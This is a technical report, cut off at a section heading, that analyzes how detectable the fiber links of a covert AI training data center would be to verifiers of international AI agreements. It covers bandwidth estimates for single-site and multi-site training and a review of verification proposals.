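# Fiber links to a secret AI data center and how detectable they are

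## What a secret data center's fiber links are and what a verifier looks for

Fiber-optic cables carry nearly all the data that moves between a data center and the outside world, and people who study international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) have become interested in them. Researchers have proposed agreements that would cap or forbid training the most powerful AI models. A state could sign one and then break it by training models in a data center it never declared. During training, thousands of specialized chips adjust a model's internal numbers over weeks or months, so the work requires a sizable facility. A covert site is an undeclared data center that does AI work the agreement forbids or requires the state to report. The verifier is the state or international body that checks whether the parties keep the agreement.

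A covert data center occupies a building, draws megawatts of electricity and turns nearly all of it into heat, which requires large cooling equipment. Most work on detection starts from these traces. The site may also have a fiber link, which could help a verifier who had missed the building or was unsure about it. Whether it does depends partly on how large a link the site needs, and a site that trains a model by itself may need only a modest one.

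### How fiber reaches a building

Chips inside a data center exchange data over a dense internal network of copper and short fiber runs. A separate cable, usually underground or on poles, connects the building to the nearest equipment of a carrier, the company or state body that owns and operates a telecommunications network. That equipment may be a few hundred meters away in a city and tens of kilometers away in open country. From there the data travels over the carrier's regional network and, if it has further to go, over long-haul fiber, which runs between cities or regions and is typically hundreds of kilometers long.

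The basic unit of a fiber link is the fiber pair, two glass strands that each carry data in one direction. Equipment at the ends sends many colors of light, or wavelengths, down the same strand, each with its own stream of data. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, which estimates the cost of a hypothetical network of AI data centers, assumes 64 wavelengths per pair at 800 gigabits per second each. That comes to about 51 terabits per second in each direction, enough to send a petabyte (a million gigabytes) in under three minutes. It is also about 5,000 times the capacity of the 10-gigabit line that Epoch AI uses as its example of an enterprise internet connection.

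Totals for other equipment differ but are of the same order of magnitude. *Scale-across networking*, an article from Nokia, which sells these systems, gives a range of 50 to 75 terabits per second when a terminal combines 64 or more wavelengths on a fiber. A cheaper terminal that uses only the C band, the infrared band most common in long-distance systems, carries 25 to 38.4 terabits per second.

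One cable holds many fiber pairs. Nokia describes 288 pairs as having been common in new builds and cables with up to 3,456 pairs as increasingly prevalent. Fiber costs much less than digging. Epoch AI put underground installation at about $53,000 per kilometer and the material for 120 pairs at about $6,700. Builders therefore have good reason to bury many more strands than they need at first. A verifier who finds a cable and learns how many pairs it holds knows roughly the most it could carry with suitable equipment at the ends, but can't tell from the cable alone how much it does carry.

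Light also fades as it travels through fiber, so long routes need an amplifier site, a small powered hut or cabinet, every 50 to 100 kilometers, according to Nokia. Shorter links can do without one. Customers who wanted to join AI data centers asked the vendor Ciena to avoid intermediate amplifier sites "at all costs," according to Ciena's *Developing the first tailored optical solutions for scale across AI applications*, and the company designed a system that covers the distance in a single span. A string of huts is therefore evidence of a long route, but a verifier can conclude nothing about a short link from their absence.

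A site's operator can buy a lit service, lease dark fiber or lay its own cable. A lit service is capacity, such as 10 or 100 gigabits per second, that a carrier sells and runs on its own equipment, so the carrier knows how much the customer bought and can measure how much the customer uses. Dark fiber is installed strands without transmission equipment. The customer attaches its own equipment, so the fiber's owner never handles the data but does know the route, the number of strands and the name on the lease. If the carrier is a state body, the government under suspicion holds both kinds of record.

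### Finding, confirming and linking

There are three jobs that fiber evidence might do for a verifier, and they are easy to run together.

Finding a secret data center means searching a whole country without an address. The verifier needs a sign that it can look for cheaply everywhere and that few innocent sites share. Many innocent sites have high-capacity fiber links, including telephone exchanges, universities, ordinary data centers and the stations where undersea cables come ashore.

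Confirming starts from a suspected building, perhaps one that an analyst noticed in satellite images or an informant named. Because the verifier can focus on one stretch of road or one carrier's records, it can use methods that would be impractical across a whole country. If the agreement lets the verifier demand visits to a suspected site at short notice, known as challenge inspections, inspectors could go inside and count the fiber strands.

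Linking means determining whether two or more sites the verifier already knows about are working together on one model. This matters because many proposed rules apply above some threshold of computing, and sites that each fall below it could exceed it when combined. Fiber is especially relevant to linking because sites can only pool their work by exchanging data. But a cable between them proves little by itself, because companies routinely connect their data centers to copy files and back up records.

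False alarms, in which a method flags an innocent site, do more harm when a verifier is searching many sites than when it is checking a few suspects, so a clue that is nearly worthless for finding a covert site can still be quite strong for confirming one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of 1,000 candidate sites is covert, and that an unusually large fiber link appears at the covert site with 90% probability and at 5% of the innocent ones. The verifier then expects about 50 false alarms, and any given flagged site has under a 2% chance of being the covert one. If other evidence has already cut the list to five sites, one of them covert, the same sign with the same error rates raises a flagged site's chance from 20% to about 82%.

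The figure of 1,000 is plausible for a search among large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, with the caution that this is probably an undercount.

### How verification proposals treat network evidence

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) is the broadest comparison of existing proposals for international AI agreements or for ways of checking them. It sorts the measures in eight proposals by the problem they address. These problems include keeping monitored chips from being used to break the rules, keeping new chips from reaching unmonitored places, and detecting hidden capacity, meaning chips that already exist outside the monitoring system. The last of these concerns covert sites.

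For that last problem, six of the eight proposals list satellite surveillance and five list monitoring of power consumption. Only two list cyber or signals intelligence, the category that would cover evidence from network traffic. The comparison has no separate category for noticing the physical cable.

Koopmanschap and Barten then asked how small a facility can be before each method stops working, which they call the method's breaking point. They measure size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. They concluded that sites nobody is trying to hide remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, a facility that draws roughly 10 megawatts. That is small by current standards. The largest AI data center that Epoch AI lists, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.1 million.

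The limit comes from cooling. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs towers or large water-cooled plants that look odd on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. The evidence for the limit is thin, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, because it rests on a single analysis, a data center classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier detected every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those.

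Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database built from satellite images and permits, covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute at 86 sites in September 2026. Most of the rest is missing from the database but not deliberately hidden. However, Koopmanschap and Barten write that a verifier cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. An additional trace would be useful for finding such sites, provided that it fails for different reasons than the others do. Two methods that each miss half of all covert sites would together miss a quarter if their misses were independent, but still half if they missed the same sites.

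Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that network traffic could be that additional trace, and they estimate no breaking point for cyber and signals intelligence. They argue that the distinctive traffic of a training run, the constant exchange of updates between chips, stays on the internal network, where no outsider can observe it. Traffic on the outside link is modest and intermittent, consisting of an incoming dataset, software updates and an occasional saved copy of the model going out. They add that an operator who wants to hide can suppress even this.

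Koopmanschap and Barten place the data exchange of a training run on the internal network, which seems right for one isolated site. But when developers split a run between buildings far apart, some of that exchange has to travel over outside fiber. Commercial operators now build such connections openly, though Nokia's article about them is largely a sales pitch for the equipment. Signals intelligence could therefore be weak for finding a lone site and considerably stronger for linking two known ones, a difference that a single breaking point for the method would hide.

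The two proposals that do list such intelligence put limited weight on it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, include national intelligence as one of six layers of verification, each meant to give largely independent assurance. They note that states have long experience with it and may be able to use it without the other side's help. The drawbacks they list are "unclear effectiveness" and the difficulty that third parties have in checking what an intelligence service claims. The second drawback would apply with some force to fiber, because a state that learned of a suspicious link by interception might be unwilling to show anyone how.

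Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips and their supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers." One of their reasons is that advances in distributed training will let many data centers act as one, so even sites with around 5,000 chips may need monitoring. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers can split large training runs across sites with minimal loss of efficiency. Neither paper treats the fiber linking the sites as a main way of detecting distributed training.

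These plans include network measures, mostly at sites the verifier already knows about. Five of the eight proposals in the comparison would restrict the bandwidth or latency of monitored chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a version where a group of 128 chips has fast internal connections and a very slow outside connection, which could carry a chatbot's text but not the updates that training requires. Baker and colleagues would place taps on the connections between chips, also at declared sites. These measures could stop a declared data center from secretly joining a larger training run, but they don't address undeclared data centers.

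The remaining sources focus on other kinds of evidence. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, none of which concerns fiber links or network traffic. They include remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial records, inspections and features built into chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies partly on interviews with the many people a data center involves, from researchers to air-conditioning technicians. These would presumably include whoever installs the site's fiber.

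In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) discuss the role of cables in detection. They point out that any site on the seabed needs a line from shore for power and data, and that only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cable. But they identify the heavy power cable as the bottleneck, which perhaps 20 to 30 of those ships can handle, and they did not test whether anyone could detect the fiber.

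A search of preprints and the open web found no published measurement of how detectable a covert site's fiber is, on land or at sea. The search was narrow and could not have reached any unpublished work by intelligence services. A useful measurement would give detection and false-alarm rates for links of a stated size, separately for finding, confirming and linking. Without those rates, the case for or against fiber as evidence has to rest on engineering calculations, what analysts can see in images and documents, and traffic experiments that researchers mostly ran for other purposes.

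## How much outside bandwidth a single training site needs

A site that trains a model by itself may send and receive more than the dataset, software updates and saved copies that Koopmanschap and Barten list. People may operate the site and do research on it remotely, and the model may use outside tools or serve users. Simple arithmetic still mostly supports Koopmanschap and Barten's view that the traffic is modest, with video as the main exception.

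The link speed a task requires is the amount of data to be moved divided by the time the operator can wait. Link speeds are given in bits and storage sizes in bytes. A byte is eight bits, so a 10-gigabit-per-second link moves at most 1.25 gigabytes per second. Real transfers are somewhat slower, so the times below are minimums. Where the size of the site matters, the examples assume 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect other detection methods to start failing.

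### Training data

Language models process text as tokens, fragments of words that average about four bytes in English. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, the company trained its trillion-parameter Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens. That is about 62 terabytes of text, which a 10-gigabit link carries in 14 hours. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, used more than 32 trillion tokens for its V4 models, according to *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026). That is at least 128 terabytes, which takes at least 28 hours on the same link. Both transfers are short compared with a training run that lasts weeks or months.

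The four-byte figure is approximate, because some tokenizers pack more text into each token than others. The 12.5 trillion training tokens in *Motif 3* (2026), the report on another large model, would be more than 15 trillion under any of the tokenizers its developers used for comparison. The site could also receive token numbers instead of text. Scher and Thiergart count 17 bits per token, just over two bytes, which would cut DeepSeek's corpus to about 68 terabytes. These differences don't affect the conclusion, since even ten times DeepSeek's corpus would take only 12 days to transfer at 10 gigabits per second.

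The data doesn't all have to arrive before training starts. Motif 3's developers began with 19 datasets and expanded the pool to 57 during the run. If DeepSeek's 128 terabytes had arrived evenly over an assumed 60-day run, the transfer would have averaged 0.2 gigabits per second, a speed many households can buy.

Raw web pages take up more space than a finished training corpus. *The Impact of AI on Submarine Cable Networks* (Carlson, 2025) lists Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, at 405 terabytes. Developers usually discard much of a raw crawl before training, and they can do that at another site. Even sending all 405 terabytes to the training site would take less than four days at 10 gigabits per second.

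Some training data needs no outside link. Moonshot AI's report describes a large pipeline that generated synthetic examples for the later stages of training Kimi K2, and a developer can run such a pipeline on the same chips that train the model.

Developers rarely say how much video they train on, and a search found no published size for a video training collection, so the usual figure of 100 petabytes is only an assumption. That much storage would hold about 44 million hours of video at 5 megabits per second, a common rate for high-definition streaming. Loading 100 petabytes would take two and a half years at 10 gigabits per second or 93 days at 100 gigabits per second. One fully lit fiber pair, at the 51 terabits per second in Epoch AI's example, would take a little over four hours.

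The true figure could be ten times smaller or larger. Models usually take in video at reduced resolution and frame rate, so the copy sent to a training site may be much smaller than the original. At 1 megabit per second, the same 44 million hours would take up 20 petabytes and load in 19 days at 100 gigabits per second. On the high side, Carlson gives Meta's data as an example at exabyte scale (1,000 petabytes), though her summary doesn't separate what the company stores from what a single model reads.

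Data can also arrive on physical media, and then none of it crosses the link.

### Finished weights, checkpoints and software

The weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, are small next to the corpus. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which takes 27 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second. Some developers now publish their models in a more compact form. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company's description of its 2026 successor to K2, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about model releases, gave the download size as 1.56 terabytes, or about 0.56 bytes per parameter. The files are smaller because Moonshot AI trained the model to work with weights rounded to a four-bit format, according to i-SCOOP's *Kimi K3*, a secondary account of the release. K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as K2, but it takes up less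 space than one trillion parameters at two bytes each.

Other open models are similar in size or smaller. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 1.6 trillion parameters for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, 1.1 trillion for Kimi K2.6 and 754 billion for GLM-5.1. The leading American companies mostly don't publish parameter counts, so their models could be considerably larger. Even a file ten times the size of K3's would take only about three and a half hours to send from the site at 10 gigabits per second.

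The final weights have to leave the site only once, and only if the operator wants to run the model elsewhere. Carlson notes that developers tend to train where power is plentiful and serve users from sites closer to them.

During a run, the site saves checkpoints, which are copies of the whole training state, so that it can restart after a failure. A checkpoint holds the model's parameters and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each one. This commonly takes three 4-byte numbers per parameter, so a checkpoint for a 2.8-trillion-parameter model would be about 34 terabytes. Checkpoints used for restarts can stay on site. If the operator also wanted a daily off-site backup, a 10-gigabit-per-second line could send each one in about seven and a half hours.

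Software adds even less traffic. Operating system images, drivers and training code might total 100 gigabytes per release, which is again an assumption. Only one copy has to enter the building, because the internal network can copy it to every machine. Security fixes may be urgent, but they are very small.

The table gives the time each transfer takes if it has the whole link to itself. Text corpora are at four bytes per token.

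| Transfer | Volume | 1 Gb/s | 10 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s | One fully lit pair (51 Tb/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software release (assumed size) | 100 GB | 13 minutes | 80 seconds | 8 seconds | Under 1 second |
| Kimi K3 weights, as published | 1.56 TB | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes | 2 minutes | Under 1 second |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro weights, at 2 bytes per parameter | 3.2 TB | 7 hours | 43 minutes | 4 minutes | Under 1 second |
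| Full checkpoint of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model | 34 TB | 3 days | 7.5 hours | 45 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Kimi K2 text corpus | 62 TB | 6 days | 14 hours | 1.4 hours | 10 seconds |
| DeepSeek V4 text corpus | 128 TB | 12 days | 28 hours | 2.8 hours | 20 seconds |
| Common Crawl, unfiltered | 405 TB | 38 days | 3.8 days | 9 hours | 1 minute |
| Video collection (assumed size) | 100 PB | 25 years | 2.5 years | 93 days | 4.3 hours |
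| Exabyte-scale collection | 1 EB | 250 years | 25 years | 2.5 years | 43 hours |

An operator who plans a few weeks ahead could bring in everything above the video row over a 10-gigabit connection, and most of it over a 1-gigabit one. The large increase in data is from text to video. For text, a fully lit fiber pair would save about a day.

### Operating the site from a distance

Some of a site's outside traffic can't be delayed. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a design study for devices that would record an AI data center's traffic for inspectors, lists diagnostics, remote administration and user traffic as crossing a site's boundary. It gives no volumes for diagnostics or remote administration, so any figure for them has to come from assumptions.

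If each of 10,000 chips reports 100 readings a second on temperature, errors and speed, at 10 bytes per reading, the monitoring data would come to 80 megabits per second before compression. A hundred security cameras at 4 megabits per second each would add 0.4 gigabits, for a total of about half a gigabit per second. Commands sent to the site are text and add very little traffic. Administrators need this connection to be reliable more than fast, because a failed part can stall a training run and they want to know at once. Operators who care about reliability usually buy a second link along a separate route.

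Researchers who work elsewhere add a comparable amount. If 200 of them use remote desktops at 5 megabits per second each, they need 1 gigabit per second when all are online. If each also copies 10 gigabytes of logs, code and samples a day, the total is 2 terabytes, which takes under half an hour at 10 gigabits per second. They can study a large model by running it at the site and looking at the results, so they don't have to download it. Housing the researchers on site would remove most of this traffic.

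### Reinforcement learning with outside tools

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks and reinforcing the behavior that scores well. Developers increasingly use it to train agents, which are models that act over many steps by running programs or searching the web. This could in principle make a training site use a lot of internet bandwidth.

The outside bandwidth needed depends on where the model's tools are. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that Moonshot AI ran this stage of Kimi K3's training in 51 million small virtual machines, isolated software environments where the model can run commands without harming anything else. If the machines are in the same building as the chips and the task is, say, to fix a bug in a local copy of a program, nothing has to cross the outside link.

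Live web access would change that. If each of the 51 million machines fetched 10 megabytes, the equivalent of a few web pages, the total would be 510 terabytes, or an average of 1.6 gigabits per second over an assumed 30 days. At 100 megabytes each, the average would be 16 gigabits per second.

A few tasks could use far more. i-SCOOP describes a demonstration in which Kimi K3 built an interactive study of the chip industry from more than 2,800 web searches and 11,000 pages of company reports and other documents. At a megabyte per search, that task would use about 3 gigabytes. The demonstration was a showcase for the finished model, and a typical training episode probably uses much less data. If 1% of the 51 million machines used 3 gigabytes each, they would add about 5 gigabits per second over the same month.

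Live searches need an answer within seconds, so the site can't hold them until night. Developers can instead train against a stored collection of web pages and software packages. Many have reasons to do this apart from bandwidth, since a fixed collection makes results repeatable and avoids sending traffic to other people's websites. Copying the collection to the site is one more batch transfer, of the same order of size as the Common Crawl row in the table.

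### Serving users

Users generate traffic around the clock, and they notice delays. With text, though, most of the volume is packaging.

A chatbot usually sends its answer in fragments as it generates them. Each fragment leaves the data center inside a small structured message that also contains an identifier, a timestamp, the model's name and several mostly empty fields. In the OpenAI format that Cankaya used as his example, a message delivering the single word "Hello" is 228 characters long, which he rounded up to 250 bytes per token.

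Cankaya then estimated the number of tokens per second. DeepSeek had reported that one of its eight-chip servers produces about 14,800 output tokens per second. He assumed a block of 32 such servers, with 6 processing users' prompts and 26 generating answers, which gives 385,000 tokens per second. At 250 bytes per token, the block's 256 chips would send out 0.77 gigabits per second, and a data center with 200,000 chips would send out about 600 gigabits per second.

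*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) estimates 320 gigabits per second for 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, at 200 bytes per token. Both estimates come to about 3 megabits per second per chip, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both take their throughput from DeepSeek and assume one token per message. The 320-gigabit estimate was also a deliberate worst case, meant to test whether a monitoring device could keep up.

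Scher and Thiergart estimated 85 kilobytes per second for a group of 128 chips, which scales to about 0.5 gigabits per second for 100,000 chips. That is about 600 times lower than the figure from Cankaya and colleagues. Most of the gap comes from packaging, since Scher and Thiergart counted only the bare tokens, at 17 bits per token rather than 200 bytes, a 94-fold difference. The rest comes from throughput, because they used published data for Meta's Llama 3.1 that imply about 310 tokens per second per chip rather than 2,000. Their result is close to the minimum a service could send, whereas Cankaya and colleagues sought the maximum.

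*Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (2026), which reports tests for the body that sets mobile network standards, found about 3.27 output tokens per message in real services. Sending that many per message would cut the 320 gigabits per second to roughly 100. Cankaya and colleagues suggest at least ten tokens per message for an unrelated security reason, which would bring it below 40. The text alone, at four bytes per token, would need 6.4.

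A covert site with 10,000 chips would need a tenth of these amounts if it used all its computing for serving: 32 gigabits per second in the worst case, about 10 at the measured message size, and 0.6 for bare text. Newer chips or smaller models could produce more tokens per chip than DeepSeek's servers did, which would raise all three figures.

The traffic of a very large company gives a sense of how little text weighs. According to *Photons = Tokens* (2026), Google's models were processing about 980 trillion tokens a month by mid-2025. That averages 380 million per second, or 12 gigabits per second at four bytes each. Even if every one of those tokens had left in its own 200-byte message, the total would have been about 600 gigabits per second. That is less than one of the 64 wavelengths on Epoch AI's example pair. (Many of the tokens were probably inputs, and peak hours run above the average,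 so the comparison is rough.)

Images and video need far more bandwidth than text. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) treats data volume as a concern for AI services mainly when rich media is involved. In the services emulated in *AI-Native 6G for Distributed Intelligence* (2026), basic text chat sent roughly equal amounts each way, while image generation was download-heavy and agents and video analysis were upload-heavy. Sending generated video to 10,000 people at once, at 5 megabits per second each, would take 50 gigabits per second.

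A covert site probably wouldn't serve the public, since the operator could send the finished weights to an ordinary data center and serve people from there. Serving a private group would take little bandwidth. If 10,000 officials or engineers all received text at once, each at 50 tokens per second and 250 bytes per token, they would use 1 gigabit per second.

The next table lists the continuous traffic at a 10,000-chip site. Most inputs other than the corpus size and the number of virtual machines are assumptions.

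| Traffic | Assumptions | Average link speed | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text corpus arriving during training | 128 TB over 60 days | 0.2 Gb/s | Yes |
| Video collection arriving during training | 100 PB over 60 days | 154 Gb/s | Yes, but a longer wait delays training |
| Monitoring and cameras | 100 readings per second per chip; 100 cameras | 0.5 Gb/s | No |
| Researchers elsewhere | 200 remote desktops at 5 Mb/s | 1 Gb/s | Screens no, files yes |
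| Reinforcement learning with live web access | 51 million machines over 30 days, 10 to 100 MB each | 1.6 to 16 Gb/s | No, unless the site holds a stored copy |
| Serving text at full capacity | 20 million tokens per second, 4 to 200 bytes each | 0.6 to 32 Gb/s | No |

### How this compares with ordinary connections

A search found no published measurement of the outside capacity of a real AI training site. Cankaya and colleagues describe a 100-gigabit link as typical at the edge of a data center, but don't say how many such links a site has. Cankaya also priced his recording devices for a case where the true traffic was 100 times his estimate, or about 60 terabits per second for 200,000 chips. That would exceed the capacity of a fully lit fiber pair. He chose the factor of 100 as a safety margin and had not observed such traffic.

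Commercial operators buy very large links. In *Connecting the AI Revolution*, an analysis from the telecommunications research firm TeleGeography, Mauldin (2026) reports that cloud, content and AI companies accounted for 75% of all international bandwidth in use in 2025. He adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are building private networks between their data centers, and that Google shifts computing work between sites to use whatever power and chips are available. He cautions that nobody can separate AI's share from the video, social media and cloud traffic on the same cables. A lone training site has none of these uses for bandwidth, so a commercial AI campus is a poor guide to what a covert one would need.

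Hospitals, factories and universities are a better comparison. A search found no survey of how much bandwidth they buy, so the figures here are rough general knowledge. Hospitals and large factories commonly have between a few hundred megabits and 10 gigabits per second. Large research universities often have 100 gigabits or more, because their physicists and geneticists exchange big datasets with other institutions.

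A covert site might train on text with 10,000 chips, have 200 remote researchers, make light use of the live web and serve no users. Its continuous traffic would total a little over 3 gigabits per second. A 10-gigabit lit service would cover that and leave enough capacity to send out the finished weights in under an hour. The corpus, software, weights and any off-site backups can move in batches when other traffic is low. If the researchers live on site and the model trains against stored web pages, a 1-gigabit line would probably be enough.

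Heavier web use or a text service running at full capacity would need between 10 and 100 gigabits per second. Carriers sell that much bandwidth as a lit service, and it would look normal at a university and a little large at a factory. Dark fiber starts to make sense when the operator wants to load tens of petabytes of video within days or weeks, or to serve images and video to a large public. Banks, governments and hospitals also lease dark fiber for privacy or reliability while sending modest amounts of data over it, so a lease alone is weak evidence that a site moves a lot of data.

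Bandwidth is therefore little help to a verifier looking for a single site that trains on text. A suspicious building with a 10-gigabit line could be a covert data center or a hospital. The line's capacity is also a poor guide to the size of the site. Traffic from monitoring, tool use and serving grows with the number of chips, but the size of the corpus and the weights depends on the model, and the operator can choose how quickly to transfer them. A site ten times as large could train on the same text over the same connection.

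## How much bandwidth is needed to train one model across several sites

A site that trains a model alone can get by with the kind of line a hospital might buy. Two sites that train a model together must keep their copies synchronized, and the bandwidth this requires depends on the model's size, how fast the sites compute and how often they exchange results. With the standard method, a trillion-parameter model needs a link of several terabits per second or more. Newer methods cut the traffic by a factor of about 100, but developers have only shown them to work on models far smaller than the leading ones.

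### Why a state might split a run

Commercial developers split training runs across sites mainly because they can't get enough electricity in one place. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), the largest runs of 2025 drew well above 100 megawatts, and projections for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts or more. Epoch AI reports that requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the American grid take over 55 months to process. Developers can request less power per site by using several smaller sites in different grid regions.

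A state hiding a training run has another reason to split it across sites, since small sites are harder to notice. Koopmanschap and Barten expect other detection methods to start failing at around 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a state with 100,000 could divide them among ten sites near that limit. Epoch AI, writing about commercial operators, noted in passing that very small data centers offer little advantage "except perhaps for concealing them."

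Splitting training across sites also gives the verifier more to find. If each of ten sites had a 10% chance of discovery (an invented figure) and the chances were independent, the verifier would find at least one of them about 65% of the time. The verifier might also detect the connections between the sites.

Using a finished model to answer users' questions creates very little traffic between sites, because copies of the model don't need to communicate with one another as they do in training. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured the traffic between two connected machines with two chips each. Training averaged about 1 gigabyte per second, roughly 100,000 times the average of about 10 kilobytes per second for answering queries.

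Reinforcement learning is also fairly easy to divide between sites. One site can update the model while the others run it on practice tasks, so the link carries new weights one way and mostly text the other. If the updating site sent each of the others a file the size of Kimi K3's published weights, 1.56 terabytes, once an hour, the traffic to each would average 3.5 gigabits per second. Pre-training, the long stage in which a model learns from most of its training data, is harder to divide.

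### From model size to link speed

At each training step, the model processes a batch of text and the software computes a gradient, a list with one number for every parameter that shows which way to adjust it. The simplest way to divide the work between sites is data parallelism, in which each site holds a complete copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. The sites then add their gradients together and apply the same total, so their copies remain identical. In synchronous training they do this at every step.

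A gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, so the requirement is a simple division:

*link speed in each direction = parameters × bits per number ÷ time allowed for the exchange*

Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate how much data sites must exchange to train DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At 16 bits per number, the usual format for gradients, one exchange is 10.7 terabits, or about 1.3 terabytes. They consider 10 seconds a reasonable length for a training step. If the exchange could use all 10 seconds, the link would need about 1.1 terabits per second in each direction, which two 800-gigabit wavelengths could carry.

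How much of each training step the gradient exchange can use depends on how well the operator overlaps sending with computing. If the chips stop while the sites exchange gradients, the run is delayed by the full length of the exchange. But the software computes gradients from the model's last layer back to its first, so it can send the gradients for the last layers while the chips still work on the earlier ones. Li, Golden and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleAcross Explorer*, describe how Meta does this across its data center buildings and report that only the exchange for the first layer fully delays the run. A given model therefore needs the least link speed when the exchange takes the whole step, and more as the operator allows less time. An operator who can't overlap at all and accepts a 5% delay needs 20 times that minimum, or about 21 terabits per second for the DeepSeek example.

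Adding more sites has little effect on the bandwidth each link needs. In the scheme Epoch AI uses, the sites form a ring, and each passes partial sums of the gradients to its neighbors until every site has the total. Each link carries about one gradient's worth of data in each direction, whether the ring has five sites or fifty.

Distance matters mainly because it adds delay. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, and Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) put the round trip between the American coasts at 43.2 milliseconds in *Multi-Datacenter Training*. They thought this delay would be hard to overcome for standard synchronous training. It is long for chips that exchange data thousands of times per step, as chips inside a building do. But sites that split the training data between them need only one exchange over the long link per step, and 43 milliseconds is under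 1% of a 5-second step.

Sites can also divide the model by layers, with the early layers at one site and the later ones at another. The link then carries intermediate results for every token instead of gradients. Suppose a batch has 63 million tokens, the largest DeepSeek used for V3 according to Epoch AI, and the model represents each token internally as 8,192 16-bit numbers. The link then carries about 8 terabits each way per step, roughly the same as the gradients of a 500-billion-parameter model. Which division needs less bandwidth depends on the model and the batch. Li and colleagues found that exchanging gradients works better for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Dividing by layers can be better for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on each token and so have large gradients relative to the computing they do.

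### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

The most complete public calculation for long distances is Epoch AI's, which also supplied the cable figures in earlier sections. Epoch AI designed a 10-gigawatt training run split across smaller sites to find out whether a lack of multi-gigawatt sites would hold back AI.

The design places a data center near each of 23 American gas power plants between Illinois, Pennsylvania and Georgia that have 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity each. About 4,800 km of fiber joins the data centers in a ring, and together they hold about 3.7 million GPUs. Running at 30% of peak speed for 100 days, the GPUs could perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations. That is about 100 times Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, which it names as the largest training run up to that time. Epoch AI's example is a model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for any one token,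 trained on 2,000 trillion tokens.

The time available for each step depends on the batch size. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but the improvement becomes very small beyond a certain size. Epoch AI extrapolated from published experiments to estimate this critical size at 1.1 billion tokens for such a large corpus. At that batch size, training on 2,000 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 million steps. Completing them in 100 days leaves 4.8 seconds for each, which Epoch AI rounds to 5.

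It then allows the exchange to take at most 5% of the step, or 250 milliseconds. Even if computation paused during each exchange, this would lengthen a 100-day run by no more than five days. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 km, and the switches add a negligible delay. The gradient is 72 trillion 16-bit numbers, or 1.15 petabits. Sending it at 6 petabits per second takes about 190 milliseconds, so the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds.

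Each link needs about 120 fiber pairs, since a fully lit pair carries 51.2 terabits per second. Buying and burying the cable would cost about $290 million. Each site would also need about 240 large switches, which would cost $120 million in all. The total of $410 million is less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion that Epoch AI estimates the data centers would cost to build, excluding chips.

The cost estimate omits the transceivers that put each wavelength on the fiber. With 64 wavelengths on each of 120 pairs, two ends per link and 23 links, the design needs about 350,000 of them. At an assumed $5,000 to $10,000 each, they would cost $1.8 to $3.5 billion, several times the rest of the network. That is still only 2 to 4% of construction costs, so it doesn't change Epoch AI's main conclusion that a developer who can afford 10 gigawatts of data centers can afford to connect them.

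The bandwidth figure is more sensitive to its assumptions. Epoch AI assumes a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, 17 times DeepSeek V3's largest. If the useful batch were half that size, each step would take half as long and the links would need about twice the capacity. Epoch AI also assumes that the exchange between sites doesn't overlap with computation, which it acknowledges is pessimistic. Spread evenly over the full 5 seconds, the same exchange would need 230 terabits per second, or five fiber pairs instead of 120.

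Nobody has built a network like this. Epoch AI itself expects companies to prefer single large campuses while they can get them, because long links add points of failure, complicate the software and require permits in many jurisdictions.

### The same calculation for a trillion parameters

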